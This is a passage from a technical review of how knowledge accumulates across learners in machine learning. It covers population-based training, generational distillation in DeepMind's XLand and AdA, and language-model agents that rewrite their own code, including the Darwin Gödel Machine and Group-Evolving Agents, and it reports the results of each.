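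A ready worker then runs *exploit*, which compares it with the others. Under one common rule, a worker in the bottom 20% picks a random worker from the top 20% and copies its weights and settings. After copying, the worker runs *explore*, which changes the copied settings, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and then it resumes training. No worker waits for the others, so the process takes about as long as training one network.

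When workers copy all the weights, r in the accumulation model is 1. Copying lets the whole population continue from its luckiest or best-tuned members. Unlike culture in Pope's account, it doesn't save knowledge that would otherwise be lost, because workers that never copy also keep what they have learned.

A made-up model shows what this is worth. Suppose each of N workers gains a random amount in every round, with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that a worker's gain in one round has no effect on its gain in the next. After T rounds, the best worker's score is roughly

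without copying: μT + mσ√T

with copying: μT + mσT

where m is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for 20 workers. The second line assumes that everyone copies the best worker after every round. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and 100 rounds, the best worker reaches about 109 without copying and 193 with it. Copying nearly doubles the rate of progress, but progress still follows a straight line. If copying began halfway through a run, the line would bend upwards at that point. Jaderberg and colleagues compared whole runs with and without copying, which can't show such a bend.

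### A worked example with two workers

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate PBT with a score that depends on only two parameters:

Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²)

The parameters a and b both start at 0.9, so Q starts at −0.42. The workers can measure Q but can't follow its gradient. One worker's training shrinks only a and the other's shrinks only b, so a worker on its own can never raise Q above 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39.

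In PBT, the weaker worker copies the better worker's parameters every four steps. The table shows how copying alone would work if each step shrank a parameter by 10% (an invented figure) and each worker kept its own direction of training.

| Round of four steps | Worker on its own | Better of two workers that copy | Weaker of the two, before copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
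| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

With more rounds, the two workers approach 1.2. In the original example, copying also produced most of the gain, and small random changes to the direction of training added a little more.

At the end of round 2, the weaker worker's score jumps from 0.24 to 0.50 through copying, while the better worker's score does not change. The better worker's progress slows from a gain of 0.46 in each of the first two rounds to 0.20 in each of the next two. It also matters that the workers keep different training directions. If the weaker worker had copied the direction too and left it unchanged, both would have gone on shrinking the same parameter.

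### Results against random search

In the real experiments, the main comparison was with random search given equal compute. For translation and image generation, the baselines used carefully tuned learning-rate schedules.

| Task | Workers | Baseline | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in 3D | 40 | 93% of human performance | 106% |
| Atari, four games | 80 | 147% of human performance | 181% |
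| StarCraft II, six mini-games | 30 | 36% of human performance | 39% |
| English-to-German translation | 32 | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

These improvements are useful but mostly modest, and they depend on having enough workers. On the Atari game Amidar, PBT with 10 workers scored 1,511, compared with 1,742 for random search. With 80 workers, PBT scored 3,018, compared with 2,055 for random search.

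DeepMind later used PBT to train agents that reached human level at Capture the Flag in Quake III and grandmaster level at StarCraft II. These agents also trained against opponents that kept getting stronger, so their final strength doesn't show how much copying contributed.

### Copied weights and copied settings

Jaderberg and colleagues ran a test on four DeepMind Lab levels in which 20 workers tuned their settings without copying weights. They also ran the reverse, in which workers copied weights but never changed their settings.

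Copying weights alone did about 5% better than random search, tuning settings alone did about 23% worse, and full PBT did about 22% better, averaging the percentage changes over the four levels. The 5% is not very reliable, since copying alone beat random search on two levels and did worse on the other two. So the combination matters here, whereas copying produced most of the improvement in the two-parameter example.

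Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same question in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on tasks with automatically checked answers. The Enigmata tasks are logic puzzles, the Nemotron tasks include mathematics and programming, and the AppWorld tasks require an agent to operate simulated apps by writing code. Each method had eight learners and the same computing budget. The table gives average test scores, in percent, over the last fifth of training.

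| Test | Neither | Copying only | Changing settings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, well-tuned start | 75.4 | 77.7 | – | 77.6 |
| Enigmata, poorly tuned start | 40.9 | 70.1 | – | 76.4 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | – | 52.2 | 60.6 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | – | 77.8 | 84.7 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | – | 56.5 | 63.2 |

In the copying-only version, all eight learners had the same settings throughout, so any advantage must have come from the copied training state. Copying added about two points when the settings were good, and varying the settings added nothing more. When the settings were poor, copying alone accounted for 29 of the 36 points gained.

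Most of that large gain came from avoiding a collapse. The independent learners, which served as the control group, improved at first, then got much worse and never recovered. Learners that could copy weights avoided this by restarting from a peer that was still doing well.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether PBT helps only by finding better settings. They combined the settings of the final Nemotron population into one fixed set and trained eight new learners with it from scratch. These did better than the original independent learners but worse than the PBT population. Similarly, Jaderberg and colleagues had found that using PBT's final settings throughout training helped less than letting the settings change during training.

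### Weak workers leap, but does the best one?

Copying can't immediately raise the best score in a population, because it only duplicates an existing network. Any new best score has to come from later training. But a weak worker's score may rise sharply when it copies a strong one, so a plot of that worker alone would show a large jump. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical treatment of PBT, calls the copying events "jumps", meaning that a worker's weights and settings change all at once.

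The prediction from evolution concerns what the system as a whole can do, so the population's best is the curve to watch. Published plots differ in what they show:

| Work | What the curves show | Effect of copying on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Each worker as a faint line, the average of the top five as a thick line | Faint lines can leap, and the thick line can rise somewhat as copies enter the top five |
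| Xu and colleagues | The average of all eight learners, smoothed over time | Rises whenever a weak learner copies a strong one |

Jaderberg and colleagues report faster learning and better final scores, but no sudden take-off in the top-five average. The abrupt changes they point out are drops late in training on Atari, when a changed setting could make a worker's score fall sharply below that of the worker it had copied.

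In Xu and colleagues' final scores, the benefit of PBT depends greatly on whether one compares the average learner or the best. On Enigmata with good settings, the best learner in validation scored 78.0% on the test without PBT and 78.1% with it, while the worst rose from 73.0% to 77.0%. So almost all of the improvement came from raising weak learners to the level of strong ones. On Nemotron, the best learner improved from 56.8% to 62.0%, though the worst improved far more. On the harder AppWorld test, the best learner scored 68.4% without PBT and only 64.2% with it, even though PBT had the higher average.

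### Why copying can backfire

The model with random gains assumes that a worker's advantage lasts, but PBT may copy a network that is ahead now and will soon stop improving. Jaderberg and colleagues called their method greedy for this reason. When they traced the ancestry of their final image-generation and Atari networks, they found that all members of each final population descended from a single initial worker.

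*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) measured PBT's long-term disadvantage with simulated robots that learned to move. Each method trained 32 agents, and PBT copied weights every million steps. After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of or close to random search on most of the five robots, but after a billion steps it was behind on four.

On the two-legged Walker2D, PBT scored 3,822 after 50 million steps and 3,870 after a billion, while random search went from 3,309 to 7,005. Twenty times as much training barely raised PBT's score, even though each copy inherited all of its parent's weights throughout.

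Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is that lowering the learning rate often gives an immediate gain, because the network fine-tunes what it can already do. Workers with low rates therefore win the next comparison and others copy them, until no worker explores any more. The second is that copying makes the population more uniform, even when the settings stay fixed. In the model with random gains, this uniformity shrinks σ, and copying gives no benefit once σ reaches zero.

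One experiment isolated the second cause by giving all agents the same fixed settings and letting them copy only weights. This beat independent training on two robots but could do worse elsewhere. Copying helps partly because it spreads the results of lucky exploration, but a population that copies too often commits to whichever agents were lucky early.

Copying less often helps. Most versions of PBT that copied every 10, 25 or 50 million steps beat random search, though the best interval differed between robots. Doulazmi and colleagues combined different intervals by dividing the population into four groups, each copying at its own rate. A fast group can take both weights and settings from a slower one, but a slow group takes only weights from a faster one, so that it doesn't also pick up a learning rate that is too low. On Walker2D, this version scored 9,545.

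Other researchers have tried to judge networks by more than their current score. An earlier variant called FIRE PBT judges some of its workers by how fast they improve. Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) found in *Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* that settings which speed up early learning are often bad for fine-tuning at the end. Their method periodically favours networks whose predictions differ from the rest, and also uses the best network's outputs to help train the others.

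### Inheriting only part of the weights

Another remedy is to pass on less. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, restart the population when its progress stalls and then double the interval between copying events. At a restart, they change the old weights by a method called *shrink-perturb*:

new weights = λ × old weights + γ × random weights

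Setting λ = 1 and γ = 0 gives exact copying, and setting λ = 0 and γ = 1 starts the network from scratch. Chebykin and colleagues set λ to only 0.2 and start half of the networks from scratch. Exact copying and starting every network from scratch both gave substantially worse results. Without tuning for individual tasks, the full method clearly beat five earlier PBT variants across eight image-recognition and robot tasks. When the earlier variants used the best copying interval for each task, one of them slightly outperformed the full method.

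In population-based training, an exact copy also starts where its predecessor got stuck, which reduces how much more it can learn. The accumulation model leaves out this effect because it treats L, what a learner adds by its own efforts, as independent of r, so passing on more always helps in the model.

Partial inheritance also matters in *architecture search*, where the outer loop chooses the structure of the network. A changed structure often can't use the old weights, for instance when one kind of layer replaces another. *Shrink-Perturb Improves Architecture Mixing during Population Based Training for Neural Architecture Search* (Chebykin, Dushatskiy and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this problem, which is to combine two good networks. The new network starts as a copy of the better parent. Each layer then has a 25% chance of being replaced by the other parent's version, whose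 weights are shrunk and perturbed.

Even when such a layer fits, it was trained to work with the signals inside its old network, and the new network may represent the same information differently. The new network therefore trains for several epochs before the next comparison. On image generation and robot control, this method did better than both random search and a version of PBT that changes architectures at random.

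### Copying between different problems in POET

In ordinary PBT, all workers train on the same problem. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) lets networks move between problems. It keeps about 20 obstacle courses, each paired with a network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It trains each network on its own course and creates new courses by slightly changing old ones, keeping only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current networks. At intervals, it tests each network on all the other courses. If a network from another course does better than the one already paired with a course, either immediately or after one training step, POET replaces the paired network with a copy of the better one.

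In one exchange, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. A copy moved to a new course with small stumps, where kneeling made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand up and jump. That copy then moved back to the flat course and, with further training, scored 349. The original walker scored only 309 with the same amount of computation, and it still had not learned to stand after 3,000 more iterations of training on flat ground.

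Wang and colleagues then ran the whole system three times without transfer. They call a course "extremely challenging" if its stumps, gaps and roughness all exceed set limits. The runs without transfer solved none of these courses, while all three runs with transfer solved some. This is the clearest evidence from PBT and related methods that copying learned weights can determine whether a system reaches a given level at all.

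This result isn't evidence of a sudden jump. A course counts as extremely challenging only when it passes all three limits, so a more gradual difference between the systems could show up as one solving some of these courses and the other solving none. The system with transfer also did much better on a finer measure of how much of the range of possible courses each had solved. But transfer was on from the start, and progress didn't speed up as the courses got harder. Challenging courses were solved an average of 638 iterations after they were created, very challenging ones after 1,180 and extremely challenging ones after 2,178.

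Extra training doesn't explain the advantage. In another test, single walkers practised on a sequence of gradually harder courses that led towards one POET had solved. They had as many training steps as POET had used along the whole line of ancestors, but they fell well short of the two harder levels. (The test does favour POET somewhat, because the targets were courses it had already managed to solve.)

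Much of the copying was unnecessary. Each of the original runs made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker, and about half succeeded, but some of the newcomers had just been lucky in a noisy test. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) required a newcomer to beat the highest of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This reduced the share of successful attempts to about 22%. The system still solved the same share of the hardest courses, with about 80% of the computation.

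## Successive generations of agents that learn from their predecessors

In population-based training, a network that copies another continues training from the point the other had reached. *Generational training* starts each new learner afresh and gives it access to one from the previous generation. The new learner may watch its predecessor act, train to reproduce its outputs or read its advice. This method is closer to human culture than copying weights is, and it suits the prediction from evolution well because a lasting rise requires something to pass between generations.

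### The test by Cook and colleagues

Cook and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They count a chain of learners as a success only if

R_T(generation G, which learned from generation G − 1, and so on back to the first) > R_GT(a single learner)

R is the score a learner reaches, and the subscript is how long it learned, so the single learner gets as much experience as the whole chain.

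The experiments used three tasks. In Memory Sequence, an agent guesses the digits of an arbitrary sequence one at a time, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In Goal Sequence, it moves around a 7×7 grid, sees only the nine squares in front of it, and must learn the order in which to visit three types of goal. The last task is a travelling-salesperson problem, in which the agent must visit every city by a short route without knowing where some or all of the cities are. In each task, a new agent can get the hidden information only by trial and error or by watching an agent that already has it.

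Cook and colleagues tested two kinds of lifetime. In the *in-context* version, a lifetime is one episode of four or eight trials. During RL²-style meta-training, the agents act alongside an imperfect companion that sees a corrupted form of the hidden information and fades out by the last trial. After meta-training, an agent from the previous generation replaces the companion and in effect repeats its own final trial while the new agents watch.

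In the *in-weights* version, a lifetime is one training run that starts from random weights. The predecessor acts in the same environment as the newcomer, which can always see it at the start of training and never at the end. The first generation has only an untrained network to watch. The newcomer is not rewarded for imitation itself, so it learns to follow its predecessor only as far as this earns points.

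### Results against a single long lifetime

The in-weights chains beat the single learner on all three tasks. On Memory Sequence, the chain needed only one generation of accumulation to outscore an agent trained for five lifetimes. On the travelling-salesperson task, the chain passed the five-lifetime agent after two generations and then improved much less. On Goal Sequence, it outscored a single learner trained continuously for the length of four rounds of accumulation.

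The in-context chains also did better than single learners. On Memory Sequence, they outperformed the imperfect companions they were meta-trained with. The travelling-salesperson routes got shorter with each generation, but the comparison with a single learner is weaker there because an agent meta-trained on episodes as long as the whole chain made almost no progress. Cook and colleagues could therefore compare the chain only with an agent meta-trained on short episodes.

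On Memory Sequence, agents that had a very accurate companion in meta-training unexpectedly accumulated less later, apparently because they relied on it and did not learn to explore. Agents with a very random companion never learned to make use of others. Goal Sequence required companions that were more accurate but still imperfect, probably because agents there must first learn to find and follow another agent. Even then, scores usually dipped slightly in the last trial or two, when the agents were mostly on their own.

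In the accumulation model, an accurate companion raises r, the share of knowledge passed on, but lowers L, the amount each learner adds. If a generation copies perfectly but discovers nothing, the accumulated knowledge stays the same.

### Primacy bias and the benefit of starting again

An agent that trains for five lifetimes but performs worse than one round of accumulation probably stopped improving early. Cook and colleagues attribute this to *primacy bias*, which *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning.

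Nikishin and colleagues showed that training too heavily on early data can damage an agent's ability to learn. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, trained it on them 100,000 times and then returned to normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. In a second experiment, an agent failed because it trained nine times on stored data for every step it took. When they gave its stored data to a fresh network, that network quickly approached the best possible performance, which showed that the failing agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

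The proposed remedy is to periodically give some or all of the network's layers new random weights while keeping the stored experience. This raised typical scores by 26% to 34% for three algorithms. Performance usually recovered within a few thousand steps of each reset, and on the harder tasks it then exceeded its earlier level. Deleting the stored experience as well seriously harmed performance. A reset is therefore a form of inheritance, in which a new network learns from an old one's experience.

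Cook and colleagues tried resetting the last two layers on Memory Sequence. Resets improved the single long run, and resets combined with accumulation did better than either alone. Starting again therefore explains only part of the chain's advantage over the long run.

Comparing the first two generations avoids this problem. Both start from random weights and train for the same time, so primacy bias should affect them about equally, and the second generation's advantage must come from what it saw. This shows that inheritance works, but not that a chain would beat a single learner that could keep learning.

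Selection also contributes. On Goal Sequence, the experimenters' code picked the best agent of each generation for the next to watch, and choosing the best of several agents gives some advantage in itself, as it does in PBT. On Memory Sequence, new agents could watch the entire previous generation. In the in-weights version, they had to work out for themselves which agents to follow, and the chain of generations still did well.

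Language-model agents may suffer less from a long lifetime than the networks in Cook and colleagues' experiments. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run, which kept its files and feedback, did better than the best of six two-hour attempts that each started from scratch. A continuous run like this would be a harder equal-experience baseline for a chain of agents to beat than those networks were.

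### Distillation between generations in XLand and AdA

DeepMind used generational training on a much larger scale in XLand, a 3D world with a vast number of automatically generated games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained five generations, each a population of agents trained with PBT. Early in training, agents in each later generation also learned to imitate the action choices of the previous generation's best agent. That agent joined the pool of other players they met in games.

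The scores rose a great deal. They are percentages of the best known score on each task, so they can exceed 100.

| Measure on unseen tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile of tasks | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

To encourage exploration, Stooke and colleagues rewarded the first two generations for reaching a goal and then for undoing it. The third generation received the ordinary reward and quickly overtook the second. A curve of score against generation therefore steepens just where the training objective changed, so it would be a mistake to attribute the steepening to inheritance.

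They also ran a better-controlled comparison, in which the fourth generation kept training while the fifth learned. The fifth overtook the fourth in the same training time, both on average and when comparing the best agents. Distillation may not be the only reason, since the fifth generation had an additional skilled player to train with.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which introduced DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), describes a better-controlled test. A teacher trained for 25 billion steps, and a new network with the same architecture then learned from it by distillation. The student scored much higher than the teacher did with further training, even when the teacher's first 25 billion steps were added to the student's total. The gap was widest on the tasks where the agents did worst. A third generation, distilled from the second, improved again but by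 less.

The DeepMind team suspects that the teacher had formed poor internal representations early in training, another case of primacy bias. Distillation passes on the teacher's choices while the student learns its own representations. PBT's exact copying would have passed on the poor representations too.

In another experiment, a large network learned well only when it had a teacher. Without one, a transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. When it learned from a 23-million-parameter teacher for the first 4 billion of 22 billion steps, it clearly outperformed the smaller network. This large difference between two finished runs suggests that a little inheritance at the right time can make use of capacity that would otherwise be wasted. The result resembles Pope's idea of wasted learning, except that here the network's size was wasted.

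### Learning to imitate

A demonstration helps an agent only if the agent can remember and use it. DeepMind tested this by letting a skilled teacher control AdA's body for the first trial of a task. AdA then did better than without a demonstration, but not as well as the teacher. It could usually repeat solutions that involved one or two of the world's hidden rules. When a solution involved three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring.

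If this is typical, r will fall as knowledge becomes more complex, so a chain that relies on demonstrations will improve more slowly as it advances. But AdA had never trained on demonstrations, and an agent that had might remember more.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, studied how an agent acquires this skill. Their agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden cyclic order, in a world where an expert bot comes and goes. They measure transmission from the expert as

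CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. The A terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole episode, for none of it, and for the first half. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT near 0. An agent that only follows the expert scores E when the expert stays throughout, E/2 when the expert leaves halfway, and 0 when alone, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route after the expert leaves has a CT near 1.

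In a simple world with four spheres, training went through four phases. The agent first explored without much success. It then learned to follow the expert bot, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the route, and CT approached 1. Finally, CT fell towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the bot. It became slightly more efficient than the bot, which always passed through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

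An agent that never met the expert learned to avoid the spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues also tested a version with five spheres, where a random order is right only once in twelve attempts. There, an agent scored zero when they removed either its memory or the extra training signal that made it attend to the expert.

So an agent can develop the ability to learn from a predecessor partway through training, and can then reach skills that trial and error alone did not produce. But the experiment has only one teacher and one learner. Once an agent knows the cycle, it can only repeat it, so later generations have little to add. Cook and colleagues designed Goal Sequence partly to remove this limit.

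### Advice and shared skills among language models

Language models can already read and write, so a chain of agents that use them can pass on knowledge without first learning to imitate. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built chains of ten artificial players. Each player had two lives in a simple video game, then wrote advice for the next. The players worked out the game's rules in the form of a small program and used a language model to write and interpret the advice.

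The first player had already mastered two of the ten games. In some of the others, the chain came close to mastery in the second generation, and in the rest it improved more gradually. Two games had occasional setbacks. In one of them, two strategies work but each message describes only one, so later players may never try the other.

Colas and colleagues did not compare the chain with one long-lived player, but their other results suggest that the chain would not do better. Ten players with two lives each use 20 lives in total, while a single player of the same kind typically solved all ten games within ten lives. Advice let short-lived players catch up with a longer-lived one, but that does not meet Cook and colleagues' criterion.

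Sharing can also make a population perform worse. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small language models solved mathematics and science problems and trained on one another's solutions. A solution entered the shared memory only if all the other models judged it correct. The population improved steadily from round to round, and the models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 points on average across four tests, reaching a final average of 54.8%. Without the peer check, the final average was 37.8%, below the starting average of 41.5%. The same models continue from round to round, so this is not strictly generational training, but it shows how much the outcome depends on filtering what gets passed on.

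The direction of change can also depend on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a donation game for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no condition without selection, so part of the change may come from a bias in how each model rewrites strategies.

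Two other studies found signs of cumulative culture under some conditions. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not have constructed them alone. In *TerraLingua* (2026), societies of agents built on earlier creations when environmental pressure, limited cognition and shared artefacts reinforced one another. Otherwise, the societies collapsed or stopped developing.

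*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) made the strictest comparison. Its agents revise *skill files*, which are written instructions for doing a task. The study compared groups of five agents that could copy one another's files with groups of five that could not, and counted every token that any agent used. For the same number of tokens, copying improved accuracy by 0.14 percentage points with one model and 0.98 with another, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. With copying, one model improved sooner but finished at about the same level, and the other used about a third fewer tokens.

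Agents revised copied skills and passed them on again, so knowledge accumulated in a sense, but the population's skills became less varied. With one model, the five final skills descended from one early revision on average, compared with nearly five when agents worked alone. One model did 2.4 points better when its agents spread four observations of their peers over the whole run than when they made all four early, because the peers had skills worth copying later in the run.

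Jha and colleagues also used a simpler test, a slot machine with 25 arms, to check whether the problem was the information or the models. A hand-written rule did better when it could watch others, but none of three language models clearly did. With one model, 93% of the time the copied arm was better than any the agent had found itself, yet the group soon stopped trying other arms. These were inexpensive models of moderate ability, and stronger ones may copy more wisely.

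### The shape of the gains

In the basic accumulation model, each generation gains less than the one before, so the first gain after inheritance begins should be the largest. AdA's three generations fit this pattern, as do the in-weights results on the travelling-salesperson task. The model predicts steady growth like Zhuang's when r is close to 1, which is plausible for models that keep their own weights between rounds. When r varies with the quality of each message, one would expect setbacks like those in the video games.

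The fit is loose because scores have a maximum. An agent can do no better than take the shortest route or complete all four levels of a game. When scores level off, knowledge may be getting lost between generations, or there may be little left to learn.

Almost any gain looks steep beside a flat trend, so the first step counts as a jump only if it is large enough. On Memory Sequence, the first step raised performance above what five lifetimes of training achieved, although primacy bias had weakened that baseline.

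These experiments are also weak evidence about whether growth could eventually speed up. None of the chains of learners ran for more than ten generations, which is too few to distinguish a chain that will stall from one that will accelerate.

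## Language-model agents that rewrite themselves and share experience

A language-model agent consists of a model and a program around it, which holds the prompts, the tools and the rules for when to retry. Since the program is ordinary code, an agent that can write code can also edit its own program. In several research systems, agents do this repeatedly, while an outer loop tests each new version and picks which version to edit next. Unlike the newcomers in generational training, each new version starts with its parent's whole program. In some of these systems, it can also learn from versions outside its line of descent. Researchers can switch this sharing on or off, which allows a fairly direct test of what inheritance does.

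### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known of these systems in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on coding tasks instead. The language model is frozen, so the system can learn only by changing the code around it.

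A run starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate reasoning model typically reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then implements the improvement in a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

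*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an analysis of the published logs, gives the chance of picking a parent as proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the share of tasks the agent solves, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth of them. After nine children, the better agent's weight drops to 0.05, so the system is about as likely to try the weaker one.

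Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, 225 coding exercises in six languages. The agents learned to view part of a file, to replace a single string instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and pick the best. The table compares the full system with three reduced versions, with Polyglot scores from a smaller set of tasks.

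| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, small set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

New agents inherit their parent's code in all four versions of the system. Without an archive, this led to almost no improvement, because every later agent inherited the mistakes too, and one bad edit could hold them all back.

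Comparing the full system with the fixed-editor version, in which the starting agent makes every edit, tests whether better agents are also better at improving agents, which is the self-reinforcing case in the accumulation model. On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points and the fixed-editor version gained 19, so the feedback added about 11. This estimate rests on one run of each version. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system, three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They describe the full system's progress as continuous, while the fixed-editor version improved early and then tapered off.

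The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers two later systems of this kind. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores a parent agent partly by its descendants' performance, and Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while working on a task.

### Sharing records between branches

In the DGM, a useful tool reaches only the descendants of the agent that created it. If an agent in another branch creates a second useful tool, no agent will have both unless an agent in one branch independently creates the other branch's tool.

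Group-Evolving Agents (GEA), by Weng and colleagues, removes this isolation. In each round, the system picks two parents, and each reads the other's records as well as its own before editing its code. In the comparison system, which follows the DGM, a parent sees only its own records. Both systems produced 60 agents on SWE-bench, GEA in 30 rounds of two and the comparison system in 60 rounds of one. On Polyglot, both produced 40.

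| Measure | Isolated branches | Shared records |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Fifth-best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Best agent, Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best one (SWE-bench) | 9 | 17 |
| Key tools in the best agent, out of nine (SWE-bench) | 5 | 8 |

Weng and colleagues traced nine tools that drove the improvement. When branches were isolated, four of the tools appeared in the population but never reached the best agent, including one that an agent had found by iteration 9. When branches shared records, the best agent had eight of the nine, and five of these had come from different parents. The loss in isolated branches resembles the wasted learning in Pope's account, although less is lost with an archive than through death, because the system can still return to a neglected branch.

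The count of ancestors is weaker evidence, since an agent that draws on two parents in every round will tend to have more ancestors anyway. A separate test shows more directly that agents used the shared records. Weng and colleagues planted bugs in an agent's code, and the agent took 1.4 rounds on average to repair them when it could read the records of a healthy companion and 5 rounds when it could not.

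### Separating the model upgrade from sharing

The Polyglot runs also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. Weng and colleagues report that GEA improved faster than the comparison system in the middle and late stages, and suggest that by then it had more discoveries to combine. But the model upgrade happened during the same period, so it may also have contributed to the faster improvement.

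The earlier DGM results show how much a model upgrade alone can raise an agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues switched their best SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without changing its code, its score rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The same switch barely changed the starting agent's score, which went from 20.0% to 19.0%. A better program can therefore get more out of a better model. Giving both systems the same upgrade doesn't fully remove the problem, because whichever system has the better program at the time may gain more.

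GEA's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench combines better code with an upgrade to a stronger model. The final gaps of 14.3 and 20.0 points are better evidence that sharing helps, though they include any extra benefit GEA drew from the upgrade. GEA also picks parents by a different rule, multiplying an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which is how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of similar agents. Testing the last pre-upgrade agents on the stronger model would show how much of the later gain came from new code.

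Another weakness is that GEA's Polyglot score comes from a single run, as Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *MetaShare*. Cost is a likely reason, since Weng and colleagues put one SWE-bench run at about $13,000 for each method.

### Reruns with a fixed model

In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) reran GEA with one inexpensive model for both task-solving and self-editing throughout each run. Over ten generations of two agents each, GEA's score rose from 52.0% to 68.9% on SWE-bench and from 65.1% to 90.8% on Polyglot. Most of the tasks behind these scores were not used in the search. Large gains therefore don't require upgrading the model, but the experiment did not include a version with isolated branches, so it can't show how much of the gain came from sharing experience.

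Yan and colleagues propose a method for agents to share experience more widely. A language model compares how the whole population handled a task, then writes a short note on how often agents succeeded, what may explain their different results, and which parts of the code to check. The method raised the scores to 72.1% and 96.7%, and used 36% and 59% fewer tokens than GEA.

The timing of the gain on Polyglot is especially relevant to the prediction from evolution. Population-wide comparison needs records from at least three agents, and the population reaches three only after the first generation, so the comparison can first affect the second generation. By that generation, the versions with the comparison had already reached 95.0% to 98.3% on the 60 tasks used for the search, while the versions without it were at 80.0% to 85.0%. The starting agent had solved about 72%. The versions with the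 comparison ended at 98.3% to 100%, and those without it rose in isolated steps to between 90.0% and 93.3%.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to the predicted pattern, in which the curve turns upwards as soon as a new channel opens while matched runs stay behind. But one earlier generation can't establish a trend, and scores were too close to the 100% maximum to show what would have happened next. The slower versions also shared experience, mostly between parents. One of them gave its agents a separate summary of every other agent's record but did no better than the rest. So the gain came from comparing the records, and passing on more of them did not help.

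Yan and colleagues also measured how much knowledge remains scattered across agents. In every Polyglot run of GEA, at least one agent solved each of the 60 search tasks, but the best agent solved 85.6% on average. They interpret this gap as useful ability that the best agent failed to absorb. But some of the gap must be luck, because when they tested a single GEA agent five times, it solved 92.0% of the tasks on average and every task at least once.

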